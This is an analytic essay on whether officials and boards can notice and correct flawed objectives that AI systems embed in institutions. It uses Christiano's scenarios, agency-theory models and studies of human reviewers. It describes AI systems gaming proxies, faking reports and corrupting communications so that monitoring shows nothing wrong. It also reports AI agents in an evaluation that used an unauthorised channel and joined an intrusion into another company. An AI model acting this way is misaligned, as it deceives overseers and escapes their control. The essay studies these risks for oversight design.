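# Can people who are formally in charge of an institution correct the flawed objectives that AI builds into it?

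## The question and the scenario behind it

Companies and governments run on procedures such as forms, scoring rules, budgets, software and laws. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these. AI systems now draft a growing share of them, and some researchers expect AI to design many of them too. Most of this drafting is done by large language models, which are programs that produce text and code after training on large amounts of both. The legal powers of the people in charge have hardly changed. A minister still signs the regulation, a board still adopts the budget, and either can call a halt. Researchers disagree about whether those powers would be enough to correct the problem if an AI system built the wrong goal into an institution, and in particular about whether the people in charge would find out.

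### How an objective settles into an institution

Suppose a city sets up an office to help tenants whose landlords will not make repairs. The city wants working boilers and dry walls, but nobody at city hall can visit every flat, so managers count closed cases instead. That count is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. It works well enough at first, because most cases close after a repair. But cases also close when tenants give up or move out, and the count includes those too.

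An objective flaw is a difference between what a system pursues, by construction or through training, and what the people it serves want from it. Here the office pursues closures and the tenants want repairs. The flaw does little damage while it exists only in a monthly report, because the staff know what the office is for and can ignore the number. It does more once it is built into the daily routine. The case software sorts the queue so that quick closures come first. A rule closes any file after fourteen days without a reply from the tenant. Closures feed the score that decides bonuses, and the training manual teaches new staff to keep that score up. The office now has an embedded objective, which is a goal that its software, rules, scores and procedures put into effect without anyone choosing it afresh. Clerks who follow the manual serve that goal even if they have never thought of closures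 as a goal.

Suppose the city now asks an AI system to redesign the office to improve its closure rate. The system tries several thousand versions of the office's standard letter and keeps the one followed by the most file closures. That version happens to be so confusing that many tenants never answer it. The director sees a better rate, a shorter queue and fewer complaints, and approves the redesign. She has full formal authority, meaning the recognised right to decide, which includes the right to overrule or stop the system. She could quickly remove the fourteen-day rule. Whether she also has real authority, meaning effective control over what the office does, depends on whether anything would lead her to look at that rule.

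### Christiano's two scenarios

Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, has told the larger version of this story twice. In an interview with Filan (2021), he described an aligned AI system as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. In both versions of the story, the world fails to achieve alignment, but nothing dramatic happens for a long time.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) began with the difference between goals that can be pursued by trial and error and goals that can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, because the result is easy to check. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants requires understanding the question, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano's other examples included reducing reported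 crimes versus preventing crime, and increasing one's wealth on paper versus increasing one's effective control over resources. Institutions already tend to pursue the more measurable goal in each pair. Christiano argued that machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goal because it can search an enormous range of strategies for whatever improves the measured result.

In the scenario, people first construct proxies for what they care about. Profit stands in for value to consumers, and low complaints and a reported sense of security stand in for public safety. Under heavy optimisation, the proxies stop tracking these goals. A police force, for instance, can reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding its own failures. People notice this, and for a while they cope by improving the proxies and adding ad hoc restrictions against manipulation. But the system keeps growing more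 complex, and eventually the repairs become "too challenging for human reasoning to solve directly". People then leave the repairs to trial and error as well, which requires some easily measured sign that a repair has worked. That sign is another proxy, so the original problem recurs. Later, large-scale attempts at reform run into the combined effect of millions of optimising systems, each with a simple goal.

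Christiano doubted that people would ever agree on when things had gone wrong, though many would vaguely sense that something had. A state that sharply slowed its adoption of AI would fall behind economically and militarily, and in the meantime people really would be getting richer. The second part of the essay deals with a different danger, AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, but one of its endings also concerns institutions. In that ending, leaders discover one day that they do not control the armies and bureaucracies they nominally lead.

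Filan asked why anyone would keep applying repairs that leave the underlying problem alone. Christiano answered with the example of an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. If the employee fools the boss for a week, the boss can start judging each week's work a month later, and the trick no longer works. Lengthening the review deals with every failure seen so far. It does not deal with misconduct that takes longer to come to light than any review has lasted, or that is more elaborate than anything on record, and it is hard to show in any given year that such misconduct is coming. He compared the people at the top of this world to a very rich man who gives instructions, finds that they have no effect, and never learns whom to hold accountable.

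In his more detailed second story, from 2021, machine learning runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. It also designs robots, audits firms, invests people's savings and helps the military decide which drones to buy. Soon nobody can explain why one factory design is better than another, or follow the case for an investment, so people judge by results. Companies pay their shareholders, cities stay safe in war games, customers like the products, and account balances go up.

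Some of the results turn out to be false. An AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter that doesn't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city but make everything there appear fine by corrupting the city's outgoing communications. These problems are not hard to fix. People train the systems on the corrected figures, heavily penalize any gain that later proves fraudulent, and check the communications against satellites. They then audit the auditors and back up each camera with a hundred others.

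These repairs work, as far as anyone can tell. Treaties that nobody understands seem to hold, because nobody is dying. People are healthier and happier in every way they can measure. The automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories, and chief executives can talk about their own firms only because AI assistants supply the talking points. People could still shut everything down, but no country could do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Through years of sensible repairs, people have built a monitoring system that ensures no trouble is ever reported. Its silence was good evidence that all was well only while they still understood the world it monitored, and they can no longer tell a true warning from a false one. They still train AIs to warn them of problems, but these AIs can always produce something frightening, and people have grown numb to it. Eventually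 the monitoring fails without any report showing it, and people lose control completely or die.

Christiano's story differs from what he expected in three ways: alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He thought a much slower transition would make it significantly less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems. In the 2019 comment thread on *What failure looks like*, he had already said that in his median outcome, people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. The stories are still useful for thinking about institutions, because the people in them are reasonably careful and never sign away a legal power.

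### The same worry about governments

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. In this account, economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people: a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers can refuse orders. As AI takes over the work, that dependence shrinks and deliberate steering becomes much less effective. An institution can then drift away from what people want even if each AI system in it follows its local instructions, whereas in Christiano's stories the machines themselves pursue the wrong thing. A flawed objective can therefore come from an institution's incentives as well as from a model's training.

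Their passage on the state comes closest to the question of formal authority. Politicians ostensibly still make the decisions, but they rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the law already is. AI systems also implement much of the resulting policy, while humans "nominally maintain sovereignty". Oversight boards remain but struggle to control the web of systems involved, and anyone who wants to review a decision may need yet more AI to do it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the end point as an equilibrium in which people keep their votes and formal authority, but actual power has moved to optimisation processes that operate regardless of their participation. On this view, each decision that bypasses human judgement leaves the institution less able to exercise that judgement the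 next time.

Kulveit and colleagues wrote all this in the conditional, in January 2025. Part of it, the drafting, has since begun. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, relays a ProPublica report that the US Department of Transportation plans to write regulations with Google's Gemini model. Officials there apparently believe that the model can do 80% to 90% of the work, and staff fear that only proofreading will remain for them. Virginia's governor ordered all state agencies to use an AI tool that scans regulations for what could go, with the aim of cutting regulation by a third. No regulation requires a human to draft legislative text, according to McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*

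Human and outside checks still exist, though. An American court can still set aside a federal rule as arbitrary, whoever or whatever drafted it. British officials used an AI tool to sort more than 50,000 consultation responses in about two hours, by the government's account, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports this and a case from Estonia, where a member of the public built an AI error-finder that flagged a fault in legislation on online casinos. The fault was letting the casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the US Congress, where staff write bills with Claude and ChatGPT, lawyers say fixing such a bill takes longer than drafting one. The lawyers are complaining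 about workload, but their complaint also means that they read the drafts and can see what is wrong with them. Christiano's scenarios concern a later stage, when they could no longer see what is wrong.

### The pessimistic argument

Kulveit and colleagues build their case on six core claims about whole economies, cultures and states, while Christiano told his as stories. Reduced to what they imply for the people formally in charge of a single institution, the argument comes to this:

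1. The people who approve AI-made designs cannot evaluate them.
2. Their approval therefore stops filtering, and a flawed design passes about as easily as a sound one.
3. When a flaw does harm that people can see, they fix it.
4. Metric-invisible flaws, which change none of the indicators on which the institution acts, survive.
5. Such flaws accumulate, because new designs bring them in faster than competitors, outsiders or AI reviewers remove them.

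If all five hold, the people in charge keep every legal power to correct the institution but cannot use it, because they do not know what needs correcting. The argument includes the claim that people fix visible harms because it explains why nobody becomes alarmed. Christiano remarked in the 2019 essay that a society that is good at stopping small failures early may get no medium-sized warning. Similarly, the director of the tenants' office may deal promptly with every complaint that reaches her, while the confusing letter keeps most complaints from being written.

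Optimists have an answer to each of the five steps, though few of them press all five. They argue that approvers are not helpless, since judging a design is often easier than producing one and an approver can refuse anything that nobody can explain. Even when approvers understand a design imperfectly, trials and spot checks can still stop bad designs more often than good ones. Optimists agree that people fix visible harms, but expect investigations to trace those harms back to the objective that caused them. They also reject the claim that a flaw can go on hurting people unnoticed. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), who is not optimistic about social peace, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for modelling only the feedback that worsens the risk and for assuming that societies will not reflect on what is happening to them. Finally, optimists deny that the removal of flaws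 must lag behind. Carl Shulman argued this in the 2019 thread, replying to Christiano that people with fairly aligned AI would immediately use it to make more aligned AI and to reverse most of the damage. Shulman did not find this wholly reassuring, because he thought that people who had already lost the power to reverse things would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

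## Formal authority, real authority and correctability

The director of the tenants' office can remove the fourteen-day rule whenever she likes, but she may never do so. Formal authority like hers comes from a law, a contract or ownership of an asset, and a lawyer can usually establish who holds it. Real authority mostly goes to whoever has the relevant information, and no document records who holds it. Correctability means that the people in charge would notice a flaw, trace it to its cause and remove it in time to matter.

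Formal and real authority are both about making a decision, whereas correctability is about fixing a mistake that is already in place. Correctability also depends on the mistake, since the same office might correct a payroll error within a week but leave the confusing letter in use for twenty years. The people in charge don't have to approve every detail for mistakes to be correctable. A city that lets an engineer choose boilers has handed over real authority over boilers, but a bad choice won't last if tenants telephone when their flats are cold and the city can hire another engineer. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. In their view, delegation alone does not disempower people, because they may still have effective decision rights, options for replacement and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

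Formal arrangements may also be a poor guide to what happens. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, takes this point from organisational sociology and illustrates it with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). It intended each agent to work in isolation, and no one had given the agents any right to organise themselves. But they found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided tasks among themselves. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

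### Why an uninformed principal approves

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) is the standard economic treatment of the difference. Its model has a principal, who is in charge, and an agent, who works for her. They could be a board and its managers, or a supervisor and a worker. Several projects are possible, and they all look alike until someone investigates. Each project would bring the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as a better career or an easier job. For each of them, at least one project is bad enough that they would not choose blindly.

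Both then investigate. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns the same facts with probability e. Either can raise the probability by working harder, at a cost. The agent makes a recommendation and the principal decides, which can go three ways:

- If the principal is informed, she picks the project that is best for her and gets its full value, B.
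- If only the agent is informed, he recommends the project he likes best. She accepts it and gets αB on average, where α measures how far their interests agree.
- If neither is informed, they do nothing and she gets nothing.

In the simplest version, only two of the projects are worth considering. Then α is the probability that the same project is best for both, and a project that is best only for the agent is worth zero to the principal. Before she subtracts the cost of her own effort, her expected benefit is

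E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

The agent has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e.

To apply this to the tenants' office, let the agent be the AI system that designs procedures. The system need not have desires, because its "private benefit" is simply whatever measure it optimizes. Let α be the probability that the design that scores best on that measure is also best for the city. Let B = 1 and e = 0.9, and suppose the designs become so numerous and hard to follow that E falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

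| | E = 0.5 | E = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's real authority | 0.45 | 0.855 |
| Principal's benefit if α = 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Principal's benefit if α = 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Value of her right to overrule if α = 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Value of her right to overrule if α = 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The agent's real authority nearly doubles, although their legal rights stay the same. The principal's loss depends on α. She loses about a seventh of her benefit if her interests and the agent's mostly agree, and about half if they mostly don't.

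The last two rows compare her with a principal who has permanently signed the decision away. Without the right to overrule, and with everyone's effort unchanged, her benefit would be e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B. Keeping the right adds E·e·(1 − α)·B to this, so the right matters only when both parties know the facts and they disagree. When E falls to a tenth of its former value, so does the value of the right, even though the formal right is unchanged.

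An uninformed principal should still approve the agent's proposal, because refusing would get her nothing and choosing for herself could get her something much worse. This assumes that a project that suits only the agent does her no harm. Suppose instead that she loses L from such a project. She should then approve only if αB is greater than (1 − α)L. If B and L both equal 1, α must be above 0.5. By approving, she would gain 0.6 on average if α = 0.8 and lose 0.4 on average if α = 0.3.

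Aghion and Tirole noticed this limit and described a way round it that resembles the optimists' advice to refuse anything that nobody can explain. If some project would lose money, the principal can withhold approval until the agent proves that he is proposing a different one. The agent needs what economists call hard information, which the principal can easily check once he shows it to her. Soft information, which she cannot check, is only a suggestion. An AI system leaves the director a useful veto if it can explain its design in a form she can verify, even if she could never have produced the design herself, but not if it can offer only a better forecast of the closure rate.

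The principal in the model also knows α, and real officials may not. An official could estimate it by comparing the agent's recommendations with her own informed choices. If she makes 20 decisions a year, she can expect nine such comparisons at E = 0.5 but fewer than one at E = 0.05. The less informed she becomes, the less evidence she has about whether it is safe to be uninformed. She could look at results instead, but if the result she sees is a proxy such as closed cases, she will learn only how often the agent's proposals raise that proxy.

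A wrong belief about α can also perpetuate itself. How hard the principal investigates depends on what she stands to gain, and in the model each unit of E is worth (1 − αe)·B to her. With e = 0.9, that is 0.28B if α = 0.8 and 0.73B if α = 0.3. A principal who believes α is 0.8 when it is really 0.3 will value investigation at less than half its real worth. She will investigate too little, so she is unlikely to discover her error.

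All these figures hold e fixed, which is a simplification. In the model, the agent works harder when the principal is less likely to overrule him, so she can sometimes gain by checking less. Suppose he is informed half the time when she checks half his proposals, and 90% of the time when she checks almost none. Checking less then raises her benefit slightly, from 0.70 to 0.73, if α = 0.8, but lowers it from 0.58 to 0.31 if α = 0.3. Because of this effect, Aghion and Tirole found that a well-run firm gives its managers more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise. It is less clear that an AI system would become less thorough if it were often overruled, so the argument for checking less is weaker when the agent is a machine.

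Other pressures reduce checking. A principal with many proposals to judge has less time for each. If a decision is urgent, she investigates briefly, and if she also trusts the agent enough, she may not investigate at all. When several principals share the gains, each tends to leave the checking to the others, unless checking becomes much more burdensome the more of it one person does. Directors who take no interest until the annual report arrives usually have to accept it because they have run out of time. An AI system that drafts more designs, and drafts them faster, would increase both the workload and the urgency.

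The agent may not help her either. A subordinate who knows something that would make her investigation easier gains from telling her only if his interests agree with hers closely enough. In the simplest version of the model, this means α must exceed e. If e is 0.9, even an agent whose interests agree with hers 80% of the time does better if she stays uninformed. This applies to an agent that chooses what to reveal to serve its own objective, which not every AI system does. The model also gives no reason to think that a cleverer agent must take more from its principal. The economist Robin Hanson has argued against Christiano's fears using agency theory, the branch of economics that includes this model.

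### What better AI does to the incentive to stay informed

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents a similar model, in which an organisation must let either an employee or an AI system make a decision. The AI's choice is closer to what the organisation wants. The employee can learn things that matter to the decision, but this takes effort, and people have little reason to study a decision they cannot affect. An organisation that needs this effort is therefore more likely to give the employee the final say. It may also spend less on making the AI reliable, and may even adopt one that is biased.

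Miller (2020), in an account of the work for Stanford's business school, describes the four resulting arrangements. If the AI is nearly perfect, it can replace the employee. If it decides but is unreliable, people have to catch its errors, which works best when it errs often enough to keep them alert. In the other two arrangements, the employee decides. A good AI can support the employee without destroying the motive to work, for instance by ranking loan applications and leaving the lending decision to a person. In the "antagonistic" arrangement, the AI recommends things the employee dislikes. For example, a manager who prefers to hire people like himself has to read every application if he wants to argue against an unbiased ranking. If the organisation let the AI overrule him, he would have little reason to read any.

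An improvement in the AI can therefore leave the organisation worse off if people respond by becoming less attentive. The same effect appears in the formula for what a principal gains by investigating, (1 − αe)·B. With α = 0.8, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces that gain from 0.60B to 0.28B. The principal's own knowledge is less useful because the assistant is more competent, so she may investigate less without being any lazier. This is a theoretical prediction about incentives, and it should be tested with experiments on reviewers' effort.

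In the model by Athey and colleagues, the AI is better aligned than the human, who brings the bias. At the tenants' office, the AI's objective is flawed and the human has to catch the flaw. The effect on attention is the same in both cases, but the remedies are harder to apply when the flaw is in the objective. Frequent errors keep people alert only if people can recognize them as errors, and a letter that reduces complaints does not look like an error. Giving the director the final say will motivate her to study the design only if studying would help her understand it, so she has no reason to start if a month of reading would still leave her at E = 0.05.

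### From authority to correctability

These models end when someone makes a decision, but an embedded objective keeps operating for years afterwards. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in a way that covers this later period, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then achieve them reliably. The goals must also be ones that would not come about anyway, which rules out a goal such as the sun rising. On this definition, people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system, and they could lose that control even if no machine gained it.

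Control in this sense has four requirements. First, people must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. Second, they need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, intervening and sensing again. Third, they need enough capacity to respond to whatever goes wrong. A heating system that copes with mild weather but not with a blizzard lacks this capacity, and so does one that measures the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice, because a powerful boiler is no help if it is set never to run at full power. Fourth, the parts of the system must pursue goals that serve the whole. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to arrive on time, because it does not steer the lorries itself.

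Control also comes in degrees and depends on whose control is in question and over which goal. The director may control her budget completely and the condition of the flats hardly at all. To find out whether she could correct a particular flaw, one can turn the four requirements into four tests:

1. *Noticing.* Does anything reach the people in charge that would look different if the flaw were absent?
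2. *Tracing.* Can they tell that the objective is causing the harm, and not a careless clerk or a cold winter?
3. *Finding a better alternative.* Is there something better that they could adopt, and would they recognise it as better?
4. *Removing.* Can they get the flaw out of every place where it operates, in time to matter?

Noticing depends on sensing, which can fail even when the data are accurate. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a bus company plans its routes from the records of its timetable app and cuts services that look little used. Elderly passengers are much less likely to use the app, so the records consistently underrepresent them, and collecting more records from the app would not help. The count of closed cases misleads the director in a similar way.

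Tracing a fault to its cause takes an understanding of the institution as well as an alarm. The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby held that a good regulator needs a model of what it regulates. Someone who does not understand how an office works will tend to repair whatever is nearest to the complaint. If tenants complain about the letter, the director may have it rewritten, but the system will then search for another letter that closes files, because closing files is still its objective. Chin and colleagues describe oversight that is bound to fail in a comparable way. A person supervises an assembly process too complex for anyone to follow and does nothing because they cannot decide what to do. The organisation chart still shows a human supervisor.

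The search for a better alternative depends on both the ability to reset goals and the capacity to act. It needs a separate test because people who have correctly diagnosed a flaw may still be right to leave it alone if every available alternative is worse. Changing the objective does not guarantee improvement. If the office counts visits to flats instead of closures, it may send inspectors who repair nothing.

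To remove a flawed objective, the people in charge have to change every part of the system that supports it. The director could delete the fourteen-day rule and still have a bonus scheme that rewards closures and a manual that teaches clerks how to get them. Clerks would then keep working toward the old goal, and the rule might come back under another name. Törnberg makes a related proposal for scientific publishing by AI systems, in which the record would link each correction to later work that relies on the disputed finding. An institution would need a similar record of which procedures depend on which objective.

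A flaw survives if the people in charge fail any one of these four tests. If they had an 80% chance of passing each, and the chances were independent, they would correct the flaw only 41% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, since someone who understands an office well enough to notice a flaw is also better placed to trace it.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a ruler governs a province whose language she does not speak, and one interpreter translates every petition she receives and every order she gives. She can dismiss him whenever she likes. But if he softens the petitions to keep her in a good mood, they will sound the same to her as petitions from a contented province. She will notice the harm only if it shows up in something that needs no translation, such as an empty treasury, and even then she will rely on him to translate the explanation.

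A second interpreter, unknown to the first, would help her most, because she could compare their versions. She could then check some of her soft information without learning the language. But the comparison would help little if both men trained at the same school and learned the same habit of softening bad news. Törnberg raises this problem for AI systems that are separate in name but share an underlying model or training data. Agreement between such systems may add little evidence.

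A board of directors that can dismiss the chief executive but cannot read the accounts is better placed than the ruler to notice trouble, because it learns of a missed dividend or a falling share price without the chief executive's help. But the directors can't trace the trouble to its source, which could be the market, poor management, or a sales target that the company's software pursues at the expense of its customers. They dismiss the chief executive because that is the only remedy they understand. The successor takes over the same software with the same target, so the flaw remains.

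The power to dismiss may still have benefits that these tests don't measure, because it affects behaviour before anything goes wrong. Aghion and Tirole showed that if the agent is rewarded enough for the principal's profit, he will always recommend the principal's preferred project, whether or not she understands it. Fear of dismissal might work similarly. But the reward must depend on a result that both sides can verify. If the board wants a sound company but rewards reported earnings, the chief executive will have a strong reason to pursue those earnings instead.

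The last case is a regulator that can switch off a system but cannot replace it. Suppose an AI system schedules all the operations in a country's hospitals, and the regulator discovers that it favours short, simple operations because it was built to maximise the number completed. The regulator could shut the system down in an afternoon, but the hospitals dismissed their scheduling staff years ago and no other system is ready. If the flaw does 10 units of harm a year and a shutdown would do 200, a conscientious regulator leaves the system running.

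This regulator has both formal and real authority, because it knows the facts and its decision stands, but it still can't correct the flaw. Aghion and Tirole considered principals who let an agent start work but keep the right to step in later. Such a principal intervenes only when it would lose more from the agent's choice than from intervening. As the hospitals come to rely more on the system, a shutdown becomes more disruptive, so the regulator will rationally tolerate more harm from the flaw. An off switch also gives the regulator only one response to every kind of fault. The regulator could have made the flaw correctable by requiring the hospitals to keep some schedulers' skills current, or by paying for a second system. It would have had to do so before anyone knew of a flaw, when the schedulers would have looked like a waste of money.

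## Approval by people who cannot evaluate what they approve

People who cannot evaluate AI-made designs may still filter out flawed ones when they decide what to approve. For example, a customs officer who knows nothing about engines may still stop most counterfeit engines because their papers look wrong. To find out whether a reviewer's approval filters anything, one has to compare how often she approves flawed proposals with how often she approves sound ones.

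### Measuring a rubber stamp

Suppose an AI system submits 100 designs, of which 10 are flawed. A careful reviewer rejects 60% of the flawed designs and 5% of the sound ones. On average she approves 4 flawed designs and 85.5 sound ones, so 4.5% of the designs she approves are flawed. A second reviewer rejects 5% of both kinds, so 10% of the designs he approves are flawed, the same share as before review. He is rubber-stamping, which means he is about as likely to approve a flawed proposal as a sound one.

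| Reviewer | Flawed designs rejected | Sound designs rejected | Designs approved | Flawed share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 5% | 89.5 | 4.5% |
| Rubber-stamping | 5% | 5% | 95 | 10% |
| Strict at random | 50% | 50% | 50 | 10% |
| Misled | 5% | 20% | 81.5 | 11.7% |

The reviewer who rejects half of everything looks strict but only causes delay, because she removes flawed and sound designs in equal proportion. The misled reviewer is worse than no reviewer, because flawed designs impress him more than sound ones. The director of the tenants' office risked being misled in this way, since the confusing letter produced better figures than a clear one would have. Some ways of training AI systems have a similar effect because they make the systems' wrong answers more convincing.

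The approval rate for flawed designs divided by the approval rate for sound ones summarizes each row. The careful reviewer's ratio is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, and a rubber-stamper's is 1. Multiplying the odds that a design is flawed before review by this ratio gives the odds that an approved design is flawed. With the careful reviewer, odds of 10 to 90 become about 4 to 86.

An office can easily count how many proposals its reviewers reject, but to calculate the ratio it must also know which proposals were flawed. In ordinary work nobody knows this at the time, and a flaw may never be discovered. Experiments are especially useful here because the experimenter knows the right answers.

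A high ratio can have several causes. The reviewer may not know enough to recognise a flaw. She may lack the time or incentive to look for it. Or she may see it and approve the design anyway because refusing would have bad consequences for her. An office that misdiagnoses the cause will waste money, for example by giving extra hours to a reviewer who cannot understand the design or training one who is afraid of her manager.

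### Reviewers who do not know enough

Governments have relied heavily on human reviewers to make algorithms safe. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for a person to oversee public-sector algorithms. He compared their assumptions with research on how people treat algorithmic advice, most of which found that people judge it badly. London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States trusted software too little, often overriding its recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised the number of people in detention. Explanations, a popular remedy, tended to increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it was wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania,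 however, child-welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

Green explained the general pattern with an old observation about automation, that an organisation installs a machine because it does better than people and then asks the same people to check it. He thought that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. This contradicts the optimists' claim that judging a design is easier than producing one, but the two claims may hold for different things. Anyone can check a train timetable for collisions, even if they couldn't write one. A judge can't check a prediction that a defendant will reoffend in a similar way, so she has to make the prediction again herself. A redesigned office falls in between, because the director can check whether the standard letter gives the right telephone number but can't see how tenants will react to it.

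Most of the research that Green reviewed is now dated. It dealt with risk scores and older facial recognition, and with single decisions rather than whole designs. He defined human oversight as human judgment when an algorithm makes a particular prediction. He proposed requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that people could oversee it, and then to win public approval before using it. That might well be an improvement, but it relies on people approving whole designs, where the pessimists expect reviewers to be weakest.

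*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. If people were better alone, working with the AI improved the result, but if the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse. This is what one would expect if reviewers have trouble telling the AI's mistakes from its correct answers, because someone who overrules a usually accurate AI more or less at random will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

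Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, with an almost entirely different set of studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers and found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The pattern therefore held despite a large change in the technology. The second figure is less certain because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself, so it rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. Both figures also rely on AI agents, which searched for, read and coded the papers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

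People in the newer experiments gained more from AI that gave explanations, which goes against Green. They also gained more when they and the AI handled different parts of a task, whereas a reviewer receives a finished product. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as leads for further experiments because the studies differed in many other ways.

Human review can be worthwhile even when the AI is better. These analyses measure average performance, and a reviewer who lowers the average may still stop the few designs that would do the most harm. Suppose 10 of 100 designs are flawed, and a reviewer rejects 60% of the flawed designs and 20% of the sound ones. She stops 6 flawed designs and loses 18 sound ones. Her review does more good than harm if a flawed design does more than three times as much harm as a sound one does good. We cannot tell from pooled results on ordinary tasks whether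 reviewers catch rare and serious flaws.

### Reviewers without the time or a reason to look

Economic models predict that people will study a decision less as their AI adviser improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 applications for a software job to pick out the candidates who were good at mathematics. Dell'Acqua built the applications from a survey that tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. One group worked without AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85%, or almost always. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised with it first, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

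Recruiters with no AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85% AI spent about 19, so the better AI did not measurably reduce their effort. Those with the 75% AI spent about 30, perhaps because people who expect frequent errors look for them.

The effect on accuracy was smaller than the paper's title suggests. Recruiters were right 72% of the time without AI, 74% with the better AI and 75% with the weaker one, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The weaker AI's advantage was clearer when Dell'Acqua accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but the evidence was still borderline. A more robust problem is that recruiters with the better AI were right 74% of the time, when they could have been right about 85% of the time by always following it.

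His averages also give a rough estimate of the approval ratio. Recruiters with the 85% AI followed its recommendation about 74% of the time and were right about as often, which is possible only if they followed about 78% of its correct recommendations and 48% of its wrong ones. The ratio is therefore about 0.6, which is poor filtering but well short of a rubber stamp. The same calculation for the weaker AI gives 69% and 5%. The 5% seems too low to take literally, given how these recruiters' colleagues performed unaided, but it suggests that people filtered the weaker AI's advice much more thoroughly.

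Dell'Acqua's recruiters each had an hour and a fixed pile of applications. In a real organisation the pile can grow, and there is an unusually detailed record of what happened when it did at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

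The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. AI reviewers did more of the reviewing instead, and the share of pull requests they examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

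These reviewers seem to have lacked time rather than judgement. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval, so reviewers were not approving code more readily because an AI wrote it. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. Researchers who analysed 278,790 review conversations found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code, but He and colleagues found no increase in rounds.

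A silent approval is not necessarily a rubber stamp, since a competent engineer may read a change, find nothing wrong and say nothing. If reviewers who approved silently had stopped catching flaws, engineers might be expected to undo more changes after merging them, but the share they undid stayed flat or fell slightly. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or people's comments had rarely stopped a serious flaw. More flaws may also have got through without anyone finding them yet. He et al. warn that counting reversals misses many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They regard their data as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but cannot rule out a slow one.

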